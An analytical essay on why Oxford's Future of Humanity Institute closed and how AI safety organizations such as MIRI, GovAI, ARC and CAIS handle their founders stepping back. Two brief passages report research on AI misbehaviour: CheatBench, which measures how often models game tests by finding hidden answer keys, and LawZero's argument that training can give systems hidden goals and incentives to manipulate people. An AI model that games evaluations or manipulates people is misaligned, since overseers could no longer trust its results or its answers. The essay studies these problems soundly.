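Sandberg's report supports both sides. He complains about bureaucracy, but he also admits that the institute invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, sent several messages to other parts of the university that were serious missteps, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as its staff grew. These admissions are more convincing than his complaints, since he had reason to defend the institute. Years of neglecting the relationship probably left the institute with few supporters in the Faculty when large grants made it much harder to administer.

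### Two measures of academic worth

More tact might not have kept the institute open, because the Faculty and the institute disagreed about what good work looks like. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious, much-cited journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom thought they also differed on hiring, with the Faculty wanting to replace a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one, while he wanted to hire for whatever problem seemed important next.

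The gap between the institute and the Faculty was narrower when the institute had little money. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and its funders expected conventional results. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers. Later, Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money meant that the staff no longer depended on most academic funders, so they had less need to impress conventional academics. But at the same time the institute was asking more of the Faculty, which still decided whom it could employ.

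The Global Priorities Institute also studied large questions about the future in the same Faculty, and it was still open when Ough wrote. He calls it less zany and easier for academics to recognize as scholarship. The Faculty evidently did not object to every institute of this kind, but this comparison can't show whether the Global Priorities Institute did better because of its research or because it handled the Faculty more carefully.

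This disagreement also helps to explain why Bostrom's fame did not protect the institute. Eminent directors seem to have protected the history departments in Göttingen, but eminence helps only if the host recognizes it. Bostrom had briefed a United Nations committee and written a bestseller, but neither counts for much by the measure Bowerman described. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to think much of the institute.

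### The controversy over Bostrom

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He published the email himself with an apology in which he repudiated it and said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Many readers, including some of his own staff, disapproved of the apology.

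The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. He went back to work, and a few months later the Faculty announced that it would let the remaining contracts lapse.

Some critics assume that the email and the closure were connected. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggests that Oxford was trying to distance itself from two decades of association with such thinking. The student newspaper Cherwell made a similar link in its headline, *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had influenced its decision and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

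The timing suggests that the email was not the main cause. By the time it became public, the freeze had been in place for more than two years, and the institute had already lost its largest team and much of its staff. The scandal could still have made the institute harder to defend. So could the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022. He had been planning large donations to fund work on the long-term future, and his fraud embarrassed the people he had courted.

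### Who controlled what

The six channels of dependence help to explain how Bostrom could remain in charge of an institute that he was unable to save.

| Channel | What Bostrom contributed | What Oxford controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | *Superintelligence* and many of the institute's best-known ideas | The use of its name |
| Money | Research that donors wanted to support | Permission to raise money, and the account that received it |
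| Research agenda | The original questions, with later teams choosing many of their own | Very little directly |
| Recruitment | A reason for talented people to apply | Approval of posts, pay and contracts |
| Decisions | Direction of the institute, with little delegation | Rules on spending, travel and hiring |
| Relations with the host | The director's role, to which he gave little time | Whether the institute existed |

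By 2020 the institute depended less on Bostrom than it had in 2005. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, had published *The Precipice*, a popular book on existential risk, and Allan Dafoe had built the AI governance team. But the institute still needed Oxford's permission to employ anyone, and having two more famous researchers did not help with that.

Open Philanthropy could not help much either. Its grants to the institute totaled over $20 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. An independent institute with that much money could have moved offices and carried on. At the staff's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request was badly received. The earlier cases suggested that an institute needs a backer with its own reasons to fund it, and FHI had one, but Oxford could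 refuse to let it spend the money.

### Would a successor have saved it?

Senior staff discussed several plans to save the institute. One was a partial succession, in which Bostrom would have kept control of the research and handed management to a chief executive, much as Amory Lovins did at the Rocky Mountain Institute. The others were to join an Oxford college, move to the Faculty of Physics or leave the university, though staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Ough reports that staff also suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics.

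A chief executive could have dealt with most of Cotton-Barratt's complaints, which concerned delegation, communication and relations with the university. Those tasks do not require a philosopher as original as Bostrom, and he seems to have had little interest in them. The best time to appoint a chief executive would have been around 2018, just after the record grant arrived and before the Faculty imposed the freeze.

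After 2020 the same remedy would have been much harder. The institute would have needed the Faculty's agreement to hire an outsider, and two people who had run large programmes there, Dafoe and Cotton-Barratt, both left in 2021. Ord stayed, but Ough mentions no plan to replace Bostrom altogether. Any successor would also have faced the disagreement about academic worth. A more conventional director might have repaired relations by steering staff towards journal papers, and the institute might have lasted longer but given up much of what its donors valued.

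Even so, the suspension in 2023 exposed a weakness that the institute could have corrected easily. Staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with them because it was a matter for the director. But the university had barred the director from doing any work for the institute. For about seven months, FHI was much like an institute whose founder has died, except that nobody could appoint a replacement. A deputy whom the Faculty already recognized could at least have asked the university whether the institute had a future.

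Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. The institute had around 40 staff then, far more than in 2024, and closing it earlier might have given them time to move together, as the AI governance team did in 2021.

### What remained

Unlike Columbia, which replaced Lazarsfeld's bureau with a new centre, Oxford has announced no successor to FHI. What remains fits the last row of the earlier table of outcomes, in which only spin-offs and ideas survive. Sandberg and Ough name many organizations with some connection to it:

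| Organization or community | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | The AI governance team left Oxford to form it in 2021 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to create it and was its first executive director |
| AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI | Katja Grace began the project with colleagues at the institute |
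| AI Objectives Institute | Sandberg started it with Peter Eckersley, a research associate |
| LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI | It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the institute helped to start in 2006 |
| Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work | It continued research on automation and jobs from a programme linked to the institute |

Only the first is a spin-off in the strict sense of a team leaving together. The others owe varying amounts to the institute, and some would probably have existed without it. The same caution applies to ideas. The closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, says the institute was involved in the beginnings of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), AI governance and the study of existential risk. Sandberg's report more carefully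 says associates elsewhere often did most of the work of building these fields.

The institute's staff moved to different organisations. Ord went to the Oxford Martin School, which had funded the institute's first years. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike, another former researcher, led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Several important lines of work therefore continued elsewhere, but the philosophers, engineers and biologists no longer had one place to debate problems together.

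In his report, Sandberg considers whether anyone could build another such institute. The strongest doubts come from an unnamed colleague he quotes, who thinks the institute depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied its structure would produce something like a cargo cult. But the colleague also thinks replication is already partly done, because the institute proved that such a place could exist and its culture has spread to other communities. Sandberg himself thinks founders of a new institute should start by asking which important topics it should work on.

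He does not want exact copies of the institute. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he mentions a friend's suggestion that every organization should close after 20 years and start again if it is still useful. He also suspects that his colleagues had come to share a picture of the future that should have been challenged more, and he hopes for several institutes that disagree with one another. He has joined one of them, the Mimir Center in Stockholm. It is part of the Institute for Futures Studies, an academic body that does not belong to a university.

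## What happened at AI safety organizations whose founders stepped back?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute before anyone could replace its founder. The founders of four other organizations in or near AI safety have stepped back to some degree, and three of those organizations were still operating in 2026.

A founder who steps back can give up management, which covers hiring, budgets and daily decisions, or intellectual authority, which means that colleagues, donors and outsiders accept the founder's judgement about which problems matter, or both. A board can vote to transfer management, but it can't make people trust a successor's judgement. If only management changes hands, someone else handles decisions and relations with the host institution, while the institute's reputation and research agenda may still rest on the founder.

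| Organization | Who took over management | What the founder did next | Overlap with successor | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Several people, most recently Malo Bourgon in 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky stayed and became chair of the board in 2023 | Continuous | Open, with a new strategy |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Ben Garfinkel | Allan Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind and kept a role in governing GovAI | Several years, in smaller and smaller roles | Open and legally independent |
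| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | No lasting successor | Paul Christiano joined the US government in 2024 and later returned | Not applicable | Open, with its founder as executive director in July |
| Global Priorities Institute | Eva Vivalt, then Adam Bales as acting director | Hilary Greaves went back to research | Probably little or none | Closed in July 2025 |

### MIRI under other managers

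MIRI, founded in 2000, helped establish the field of AI alignment. Yudkowsky, a co-founder, supplied many of its central ideas, but other people have managed it for more than a decade. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, was in charge when MIRI took its present name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2013 MIRI cut back on public outreach and turned to the mathematics of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that would be safe and beneficial.

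Nate Soares became executive director of MIRI in 2015 and kept its existing direction. According to Timelines Wiki, MIRI received large sums from cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy in 2017, and in 2018 it adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy for much of its research. It feared that others might misuse the results. MIRI could therefore raise money and make major decisions with someone other than its founder in charge.

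In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, citing how little hope he and Yudkowsky still had in it. In most fields, researchers elsewhere help judge whether a programme has failed by trying to use its results. MIRI had kept many of its results private, so few outsiders could form an opinion, and the judgement of two people counted for a great deal. The secrecy may have been a sensible precaution, but it made the institute more dependent on its founder's judgement, even though someone else was running it.

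### A new chief executive and a founder in the chair

In 2023 Soares handed the top job to Bourgon, the chief operating officer. MIRI tried out the change in February and made it official in June. Bourgon had worked there since 2012, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*. He had already been handling much of the daily management, and Soares described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo". Soares became president, a new post in which he would still help set the institute's strategy.

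MIRI made Yudkowsky chair of the board at the same time. He was already a board member, and MIRI said the new title reflected that "his views get a large weight in MIRI strategic direction". The previous chair, Edwin Evans, stayed on the board. Yudkowsky's formal power therefore increased in the same year that MIRI got a new chief executive. This is an odd form of routinization, because the founder himself took the office that now carries his authority.

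As chief executive, Bourgon had more decision-making authority than he had as chief operating officer, but he did not join the board he reported to, which included both his predecessor and the founder. Based on Quigley and Hambrick's results for companies, one would expect a chief executive in his position to be timid.

MIRI changed course sharply, announcing in a newsletter that its top priority was now to communicate with the public and change policy, though it would continue to support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

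Most of this change has little to do with replacing a manager. Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in the earlier research before Bourgon took over, and Soares thought growing public awareness of AI had opened political possibilities that Bourgon was better placed to use. The new strategy was therefore at least as much a reason for choosing Bourgon as a result of it. This need not conflict with Quigley and Hambrick's finding, because a chair can hold back a successor only when the two disagree, and here the chair himself had given up on the old programme.

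The handover may have helped with morale. Soares admitted that it had been low for years, and Bourgon wrote that it had been rough for MIRI to hear so much despair from both its chief executive and its founder. After Soares left the top job, staff had a manager who was less closely identified with that despair. That is a benefit of separating the two roles, though the evidence comes from the people who made the change.

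### Who decides what MIRI researches?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising. The board gave each of them a budget to fund work he believed in, on top of the research that MIRI funded as a whole. The founder's preferred work could then continue without his always persuading the others, and the new chief executive could fund research that the founder doubted.

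By adopting this arrangement, MIRI also in effect admitted that the chief executive's title did not settle scientific questions. The arrangement suits an institute where three people have strong and differing views, but each of them has to find researchers, which can spread a small institute thin. If Yudkowsky left, MIRI would have to decide whether to give his budget to someone with similar views, give it to someone with different views or eliminate it, and a written job description for a chief executive would not settle that.

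MIRI's staff changed along with its strategy. Two existing staff members took senior posts, Alex Vermeer as chief operating officer and Jimmy Rintjema as chief financial officer. MIRI also hired two senior people from outside, Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba, a former software engineering manager at Google, to manage communications. These appointments gave MIRI a more conventional management structure, which would make it easier to replace any one manager.

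The people who led MIRI before still do most of its public communication. Duleba's team was to work with Yudkowsky and Soares on explaining the dangers of AI, and in 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Bourgon represents MIRI in other settings, such as an Institute for Security and Technology committee on AI and the systems that control nuclear weapons. A March 2026 copy of MIRI's team page, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, lists Yudkowsky among the leadership as "Co-Founder".

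MIRI has therefore shown that other people can manage an institute for years while its founder keeps his intellectual authority. Whether donors, recruits and readers would trust its arguments without him is still untested. The cases in which a founder left for another job are a closer test of that.

### GovAI: a founder who left by stages

When GovAI's leaders moved it out of Oxford in 2021, they said a nonprofit would have lower administrative costs and more room to expand. Most of the people in its network already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Dafoe was to continue as co-leader, and Garfinkel was among the researchers likely to join.

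Dafoe also went to work for DeepMind, Google's AI company. *Allan Dafoe*, a profile by the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists him as GovAI's president while he was leading a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. The Oxford Martin School's profile, also titled *Allan Dafoe*, describes him as GovAI's founding director and a board member, and as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He seems to have moved from running GovAI to advising and overseeing it, while Garfinkel took over as director.

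GovAI still attracted researchers after Dafoe had moved. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) covers GovAI because the charity was then its legal home. The figures are GovAI's own summary of its work:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows hosted in a year | 30 (financial year 2023) | 39 (financial year 2024) |
| Applications for the winter fellowship | About 300 (2024) | More than 1,500 (2025) |
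| Citations of its research | Under 1,800 (2023) | Over 2,100 (2024) |

GovAI's winter 2025 fellowship had about 30 places for 1,500 applicants. Few of them can have applied mainly to work with Dafoe, the founder, who had a job elsewhere, so recruitment no longer depended much on him. The citations are weaker evidence of a successful handover, because papers often collect citations for years and some of GovAI's best-known work dates from Dafoe's time. Garfinkel can't take all the credit for the applications, because public interest in AI policy was growing quickly in those years and other organizations in the field probably saw more applicants too.

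GovAI released about 24 papers and reports and more than 15 opinion articles, comments and blog posts in 2024, and took on nine new research scholars. This range of work makes it harder to identify the organization with one author. MIRI is much more closely associated with the arguments of two people, and a change in their beliefs changed the whole institute.

GovAI's senior staff kept changing after its founder left. In August 2025 its *Team* page listed Markus Anderljung as director of policy and research and John Halstead as a research fellow. By April 2026 the page listed Halstead as director of research and Anderljung as principal researcher, with Garfinkel still in charge. An organization that can fill its second most important research post from its own staff probably has several people who could lead parts of its programme. The page gives no reason for the changes, so this is only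 a modest sign of strength.

### When the host wants its projects to leave

GovAI became legally independent because of a decision by its host charity, not because of Dafoe. After leaving Oxford, it operated as a project of Effective Ventures, a British charity that provided legal status and administration to several organizations. In November 2023 the charity's trustees decided that all of its projects should become separate bodies and that the charity would eventually wind down. GovAI became a separate body on 15 November 2024.

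Oxford hosted the Future of Humanity Institute and Effective Ventures hosted GovAI, but they ended these relationships very differently. Effective Ventures' trustees expected the separation to take one to two years and gave each project time to set up a new legal entity. The charity had also delegated daily operations to the head of each project. GovAI could therefore keep recruiting while it prepared for independence, which the Future of Humanity Institute could not do.

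GovAI was still exposed to a single donor's decisions after it changed host. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the following year's accounts, lists the loss of major donors as a risk because the charity relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding. The charity expected ample warning if Open Philanthropy dropped a project. Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's own funding may have differed from its share for the whole charity.

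A donor that supports a whole field, such as Open Philanthropy, makes a founder's exit easier because its reasons to keep funding an institute go beyond trust in one person. But if Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, several institutes could lose money at once, including some that had handled succession well. A study of founders can miss this risk.

### ARC: a founder who came back

Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on aligning AI systems. ARC also had a team, led by Beth Barnes, that tested what AI models could do and whether those abilities might be dangerous. By the end of 2023 this team had become METR, a separate nonprofit that Barnes also led.

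Christiano left for the US government the next year. On 16 April 2024, the day Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the commerce secretary announced him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce said he would design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security.

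Christiano's exit from ARC can't explain METR's separation, because METR was already independent when he left. But the order of events was convenient, because if the testing team had still belonged to ARC, it would have lost its founder to a government body that did similar work, and outsiders could have wondered whether he would favour his old organization. Instead, METR kept its existing leader, and ARC had a narrower programme by the time Christiano left.

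That programme remained close to its founder's interests. By July 2026 Christiano was describing himself as ARC's executive director again, and ARC as developing "white-box" methods, which analyse the calculations inside a neural network rather than only its responses. He was also a technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

ARC's experience is therefore better evidence about a founder's temporary absence than about succession. The organization survived until its founder could return, even though a two-year gap could end a small theoretical group. But staff and donors who expect a founder to return have a reason to be patient that they wouldn't have if the founder had died. ARC's survival also doesn't show whether it could have recruited a new intellectual leader.

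In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he is also joining the board of OpenAI itself. If he keeps his other posts, he will direct ARC while also holding positions at a government agency and a large AI company.

Dafoe's and Christiano's careers show how stepping back in AI safety can differ from a scientist's retirement. A retired founder might interfere because he misses the job, while one who has joined an AI company may also have a professional interest in what his old institute publishes about that company or its rivals. Neither man's appointment is evidence of improper influence, and contact with the companies may make the research more useful. But the usual advice about keeping founders out of a successor's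 way does not address this conflict of interest. A board would need rules on which research a founder employed by an AI company may see or comment on before publication.

### The Global Priorities Institute after Greaves

The Global Priorities Institute worked on philosophical and economic questions about how to do the most good. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, it was founded in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a £2 million pledge from two private donors. It depended less on one thinker than MIRI or ARC did, and several senior philosophers worked there alongside Greaves, its founding director.

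Greaves ran the Global Priorities Institute until 2022. By the time Vivalt published her plans as the next director, Greaves had taken a research post at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to a reply below Vivalt's post, so any overlap between the two was probably short. Greaves remained a professor at Oxford, and Rutgers' *Hilary Greaves* lists global prioritization as her main research interest. Like Birdsall at the Center for Global Development, she returned to research, but unlike Birdsall, she did not stay in her successor's office building.

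In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt proposed more empirical work because the institute's economists had mostly focused on theory. She also wanted a wider network of outside economists, an expansion into psychology, and more mentoring for young researchers. She said the institute was exploring what it could usefully add to discussions of AI.

The Global Priorities Institute's publications moved in the directions Greaves had described. Every dated philosophy paper it lists under risks from AI or digital minds (whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests) is from 2023 or later. Its psychologists also studied how people think about extinction and AI. Startups that lost a founder were less likely to change direction, so the institute is an exception. But Greaves co-wrote one of the AI papers in 2024, which suggests that researchers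 were taking up the subject regardless of who was director.

Funding also continued after Greaves stepped back. Open Philanthropy gave £2,065,000 for running costs early in 2023 and later recommended two more grants totalling £2,395,000. Many institutes lack this kind of core funding when they change directors. Vivalt resigned for personal reasons after about two years, and Bales, a philosopher on the staff, became acting director. Vivalt said at the time that funding was "not as free as it was previously", but objected to a reader's suggestion that the institute was short of money.

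The institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute. Its closing notice gives no reason, and the evidence for each of several possible explanations is indirect.

- The host may have lost interest. Greaves was a professor in the philosophy faculty, and in its submission to REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, Oxford described the faculty's research centres as directed by its own professors. Vivalt was on leave from the University of Toronto, and Bales was only acting director. Neither was as well placed as Greaves to defend an institute inside the faculty.
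- Funders may have become less generous. Vivalt acknowledged tighter conditions, but she made her remark before the closure and did not offer it as an explanation for one.
- The people involved may have thought the institute had done much of its job. Vivalt argued that most research of this kind now happened at other universities, and she took this as a sign that the field had matured. The Max Planck Society uses a similar argument when it closes a department.

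Greaves's departure matters much only in the first explanation, and even there the second handover looks more important. The institute replaced its founding director, raised money and broadened its research. It closed after her successor also left, when it had an acting director and had not announced a permanent one. Even after finding one outsider willing to take leave from another university, an institute may be unable to find another.

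Some of its work continues elsewhere. Greaves co-edited a collection of essays, published in 2025, on longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture, which the institute used to organize, appears in the *Annual Report 2026* (2026) of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a neighbouring centre for practical ethics. The institute's predoctoral programme in economics placed 14 alumni at universities including Stanford, Chicago and the London School of Economics. The institute's closing notice invites readers to sign up for news of any future project that continues its mission.

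## How would AI safety organizations that still rest on one founder fare without that person?

Four other AI safety organizations still have the founders who made them known, but by late 2026 none of those founders was running his organization alone. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, started LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He shares its presidency with Sam Ramadori, who used to run a company that makes buildings more efficient, and LawZero describes Bengio as its scientific leader and Ramadori as its operational leader. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director, according to Longterm Wiki. Dan Hendrycks is still executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, but in June 2026 CAIS created the post of president and gave it to Devin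 Kim, an engineer from xAI (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute has passed its presidency from one co-founder to another. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), still held the post in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a speaker's biography from a conference in Singapore. By April 2026 his co-founder Anthony Aguirre was issuing the institute's statements as president and chief executive, according to AI Fans' *Max Tegmark*. Tegmark is now founder and chair.

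The table's entries are judgements of how much each organization depends on its founder through each channel. Someone who works at one of these organizations might well change an entry.

| Channel | LawZero | CHAI | CAIS | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Heavy | Heavy | Moderate | Moderate |
| Money | Heavy | Unclear | Unclear | Light, but it relies on a few donors |
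| Research agenda | Heavy | Moderate | Moderate | Light |
| Recruitment | Heavy | Heavy, shared with Berkeley | Moderate | Light |
| Decisions | Shared with Ramadori | Shared with Nitzberg | Shared with Kim, so far untested | Mostly Aguirre's |
| Relations with the host | No host, though close to another institute | Heavy | No host | No host |

### LawZero and its next round of money

LawZero depends on its founder, Yoshua Bengio, more than the other three organizations depend on theirs, partly because its staff are trying to build something he proposed. Scientist AI, as he calls it, would predict what is true without pursuing aims of its own. AI companies train their leading systems first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both steps can give a system goals that nobody intended.

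Their alternative trains the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims and biases. The training also rewards it only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, not for the effects of its answers, which should remove any incentive to manipulate people. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles searches and other actions and withholds answers that look too risky.

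In July 2026 the team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. That should help a successor, because other mathematicians can check the steps and engineers can test whether real training meets the conditions. But if real training doesn't meet them, Bengio would presumably be the one to decide what to try next, at least at present. His two senior research deputies are Iulian Serban, who has published more than 40 research papers, and Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded the AI company Element AI. Either could probably keep existing experiments going.

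Bengio's absence would hurt fundraising most, because the first gifts pay only for a demonstration. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he hopes to convince donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the largest commercial models, because he thinks a system that monitors an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent. Raising that much money would be hard even with his reputation.

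TRT World reports that LawZero started with $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million. These may be the same sum in American and Canadian dollars. Early backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Fortune (2026) adds the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It is unclear how long their grants run. As a rough illustration, 60 employees costing $300,000 a year each would use up $30 million in 20 months. That would leave little time to find a successor and for donors to get to know that person.

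Recruitment also depends on Bengio. In an October 2026 open letter in the online publication Transformer, Bengio (2026) asked employees of the leading AI companies to leave if they care about safety. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", words no successor could use.

LawZero's board includes people with experience outside AI research, such as Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Bengio has also handed over an institute before. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and LawZero now lists him as Mila's scientific adviser. It lists Mila's president, Valérie Pisano, as a LawZero director.

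If Bengio had to stop work suddenly in 2027, LawZero would probably stay open for as long as its grants lasted, with Ramadori in charge and the two deputies supervising research. After that, LawZero seems more likely to join Mila or another institute than to raise the much larger sum that the full system would need. If LawZero won a big grant without Bengio's involvement, that would be good reason to abandon this forecast. A paper by staff working without him that developed Scientist AI further would be weaker evidence against it.

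### CHAI and the university that houses it

Russell's reputation predates CHAI and extends well beyond it. According to Tsinghua University's *Stuart Russell*, 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If he left, the centre would lose the name that officials and journalists know.

Berkeley would also have a say in who replaced him. An executive director can take over budgets and events, but a centre that trains doctoral students usually needs a professor at its head, and the university decides whom to appoint. Some senior colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI work elsewhere. In 2024 its *People* page listed Satinder Singh Baveja, a professor at the University of Michigan, among its faculty. Someone in his position would have to move or run the centre from another state.

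How much CHAI relies on Russell for money depends on whose name is on the grants, which outsiders can't easily see. If Russell is the named investigator, some of the money could leave with him or end. If the grants support the centre in general, Nitzberg could keep paying people while Berkeley looked for a director.

CHAI is much less vulnerable to losing its founder in another respect, because part of a university centre's purpose is to train people to work elsewhere. Alex Turner, a research fellow in 2022 and 2023, went to Google DeepMind to work on alignment, and Dorsa Sadigh became a professor at Stanford. Lists of alumni can overstate a centre's contribution, however. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, four years before CHAI existed, so Berkeley deserves much of the credit for her training.

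Russell is in his sixties and may well leave by retiring. If he gave several years' notice and another Berkeley professor wanted the job, CHAI could have a handover like Montreal's. If he left suddenly and no professor there wanted to lead it, the university would more likely move the students to other supervisors and let the centre lapse. Appointing a second Berkeley professor as co-director would make a successful handover considerably more likely.

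### CAIS and the problem of counting by-lines

CAIS has been hiring senior managers. Kim is responsible for the research mission, strategy, and relations with policymakers and national security officials. Josué Estrada joined as chief operating officer. In June 2026 CAIS announced a vice-president of operations, Phil Lau, to build up the organization behind the research (Center for AI Safety, 2026). CAIS also opened the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon and Congress. Isaac Harris, who served 23 years in the US Navy, leads it. In early December the *CAIS Newsroom* listed no further leadership changes.

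These appointments would make Hendrycks easier to replace, but it is unclear how he and Kim divide their work. As president, Kim leads both research and strategy, which is much of an executive director's usual job. CAIS announced Kim's post as an expansion of its leadership and did not call him Hendrycks's successor. The Rocky Mountain Institute divided work between its manager and chief scientist much more clearly. CAIS staff may know when to ask Kim and when to ask Hendrycks, but if they don't, they will probably keep asking Hendrycks.

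The Center for AI Safety has put part of its agenda in writing. In *Research Projects*, it commits not to pursue work that makes AI systems safer only by making them more capable in general. A new research director could apply that rule without consulting Hendrycks, but would still need judgement to choose among the projects it allows.

Some of the staff at CAIS are also becoming known in their own right. CAIS announced in *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026) that Mazeika had joined the 60-member panel that advises the European authorities on advanced AI models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* interviewed him about CheatBench, a test of how often AI models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. The estimated rates ranged from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok. A test like this suits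 a handover because other researchers can run it on later models.

One way to estimate how much an organization's output depends on its founder is to count the founder's by-lines. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter, which explains AI news to a general audience, is a small example. Its *Archive* lists twelve issues between 17 June and 24 November 2026, numbered 75 to 86. All twelve list Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks as authors, and issues 77 and 79 also list Alice Blair. This count leaves out CAIS, which lists itself as an author on every issue.

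Hendrycks's name is on 12 of the 12 issues, or 100 percent. Another method gives each issue one point and divides it equally among the named authors. He then gets half a point for each of ten issues and a third of a point for each of two:

10 × ½ + 2 × ⅓ = 5.67 points out of 12, or 47 percent

A count of first-named authors gives him nothing.

| Method | Hendrycks | Hiscott | Blair |
|---|---|---|---|
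| Named as an author | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal share of each issue | 5.67 (47%) | 5.67 (47%) | 0.67 (6%) |
| Named first | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The same twelve issues can therefore be read as showing total dependence on Hendrycks or none. Hiscott is listed first every time, so she probably does most of the writing, and Hendrycks may be listed only because he approves each issue. If so, the newsletter could continue without him. Research papers would be a better test than a newsletter, although the head of a group often signs papers that other people largely wrote. The most useful measure would be the number of good papers the staff publish without the founder's name, since those would show that they can choose and finish a project by themselves.

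If Hendrycks left in 2027, Kim would be the obvious acting head and CAIS would probably keep publishing benchmarks. Donor support is harder to predict, because it is unclear how many donors gave out of trust in Hendrycks. Kim had been in the job only six months by December 2026. If he were still there after three years and major donors had dealt mainly with him, the outlook for CAIS would be much better. If he left within a year, outsiders would have reason to doubt that anyone could share the job with its founder.

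### The Future of Life Institute's board of founders

The Future of Life Institute depends less on Tegmark than on the group that started it. The institute's *Our people* lists five board members: Aguirre, Tallinn, Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Longterm Wiki lists the same five as the founders. In 2026, when the institute was twelve years old, its board still had no members from outside the founding group.

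That helped with the handover from Tegmark to Aguirre, who had been executive director and already knew the donors and staff. The handover resembles the Institut Pasteur's first change of director, when a close colleague of the founder took over. But the arrangement cannot work indefinitely, and appointing a chief executive who was not there in 2014 will be harder. The board has no outsiders to tell the founders if they are choosing someone too much like themselves.

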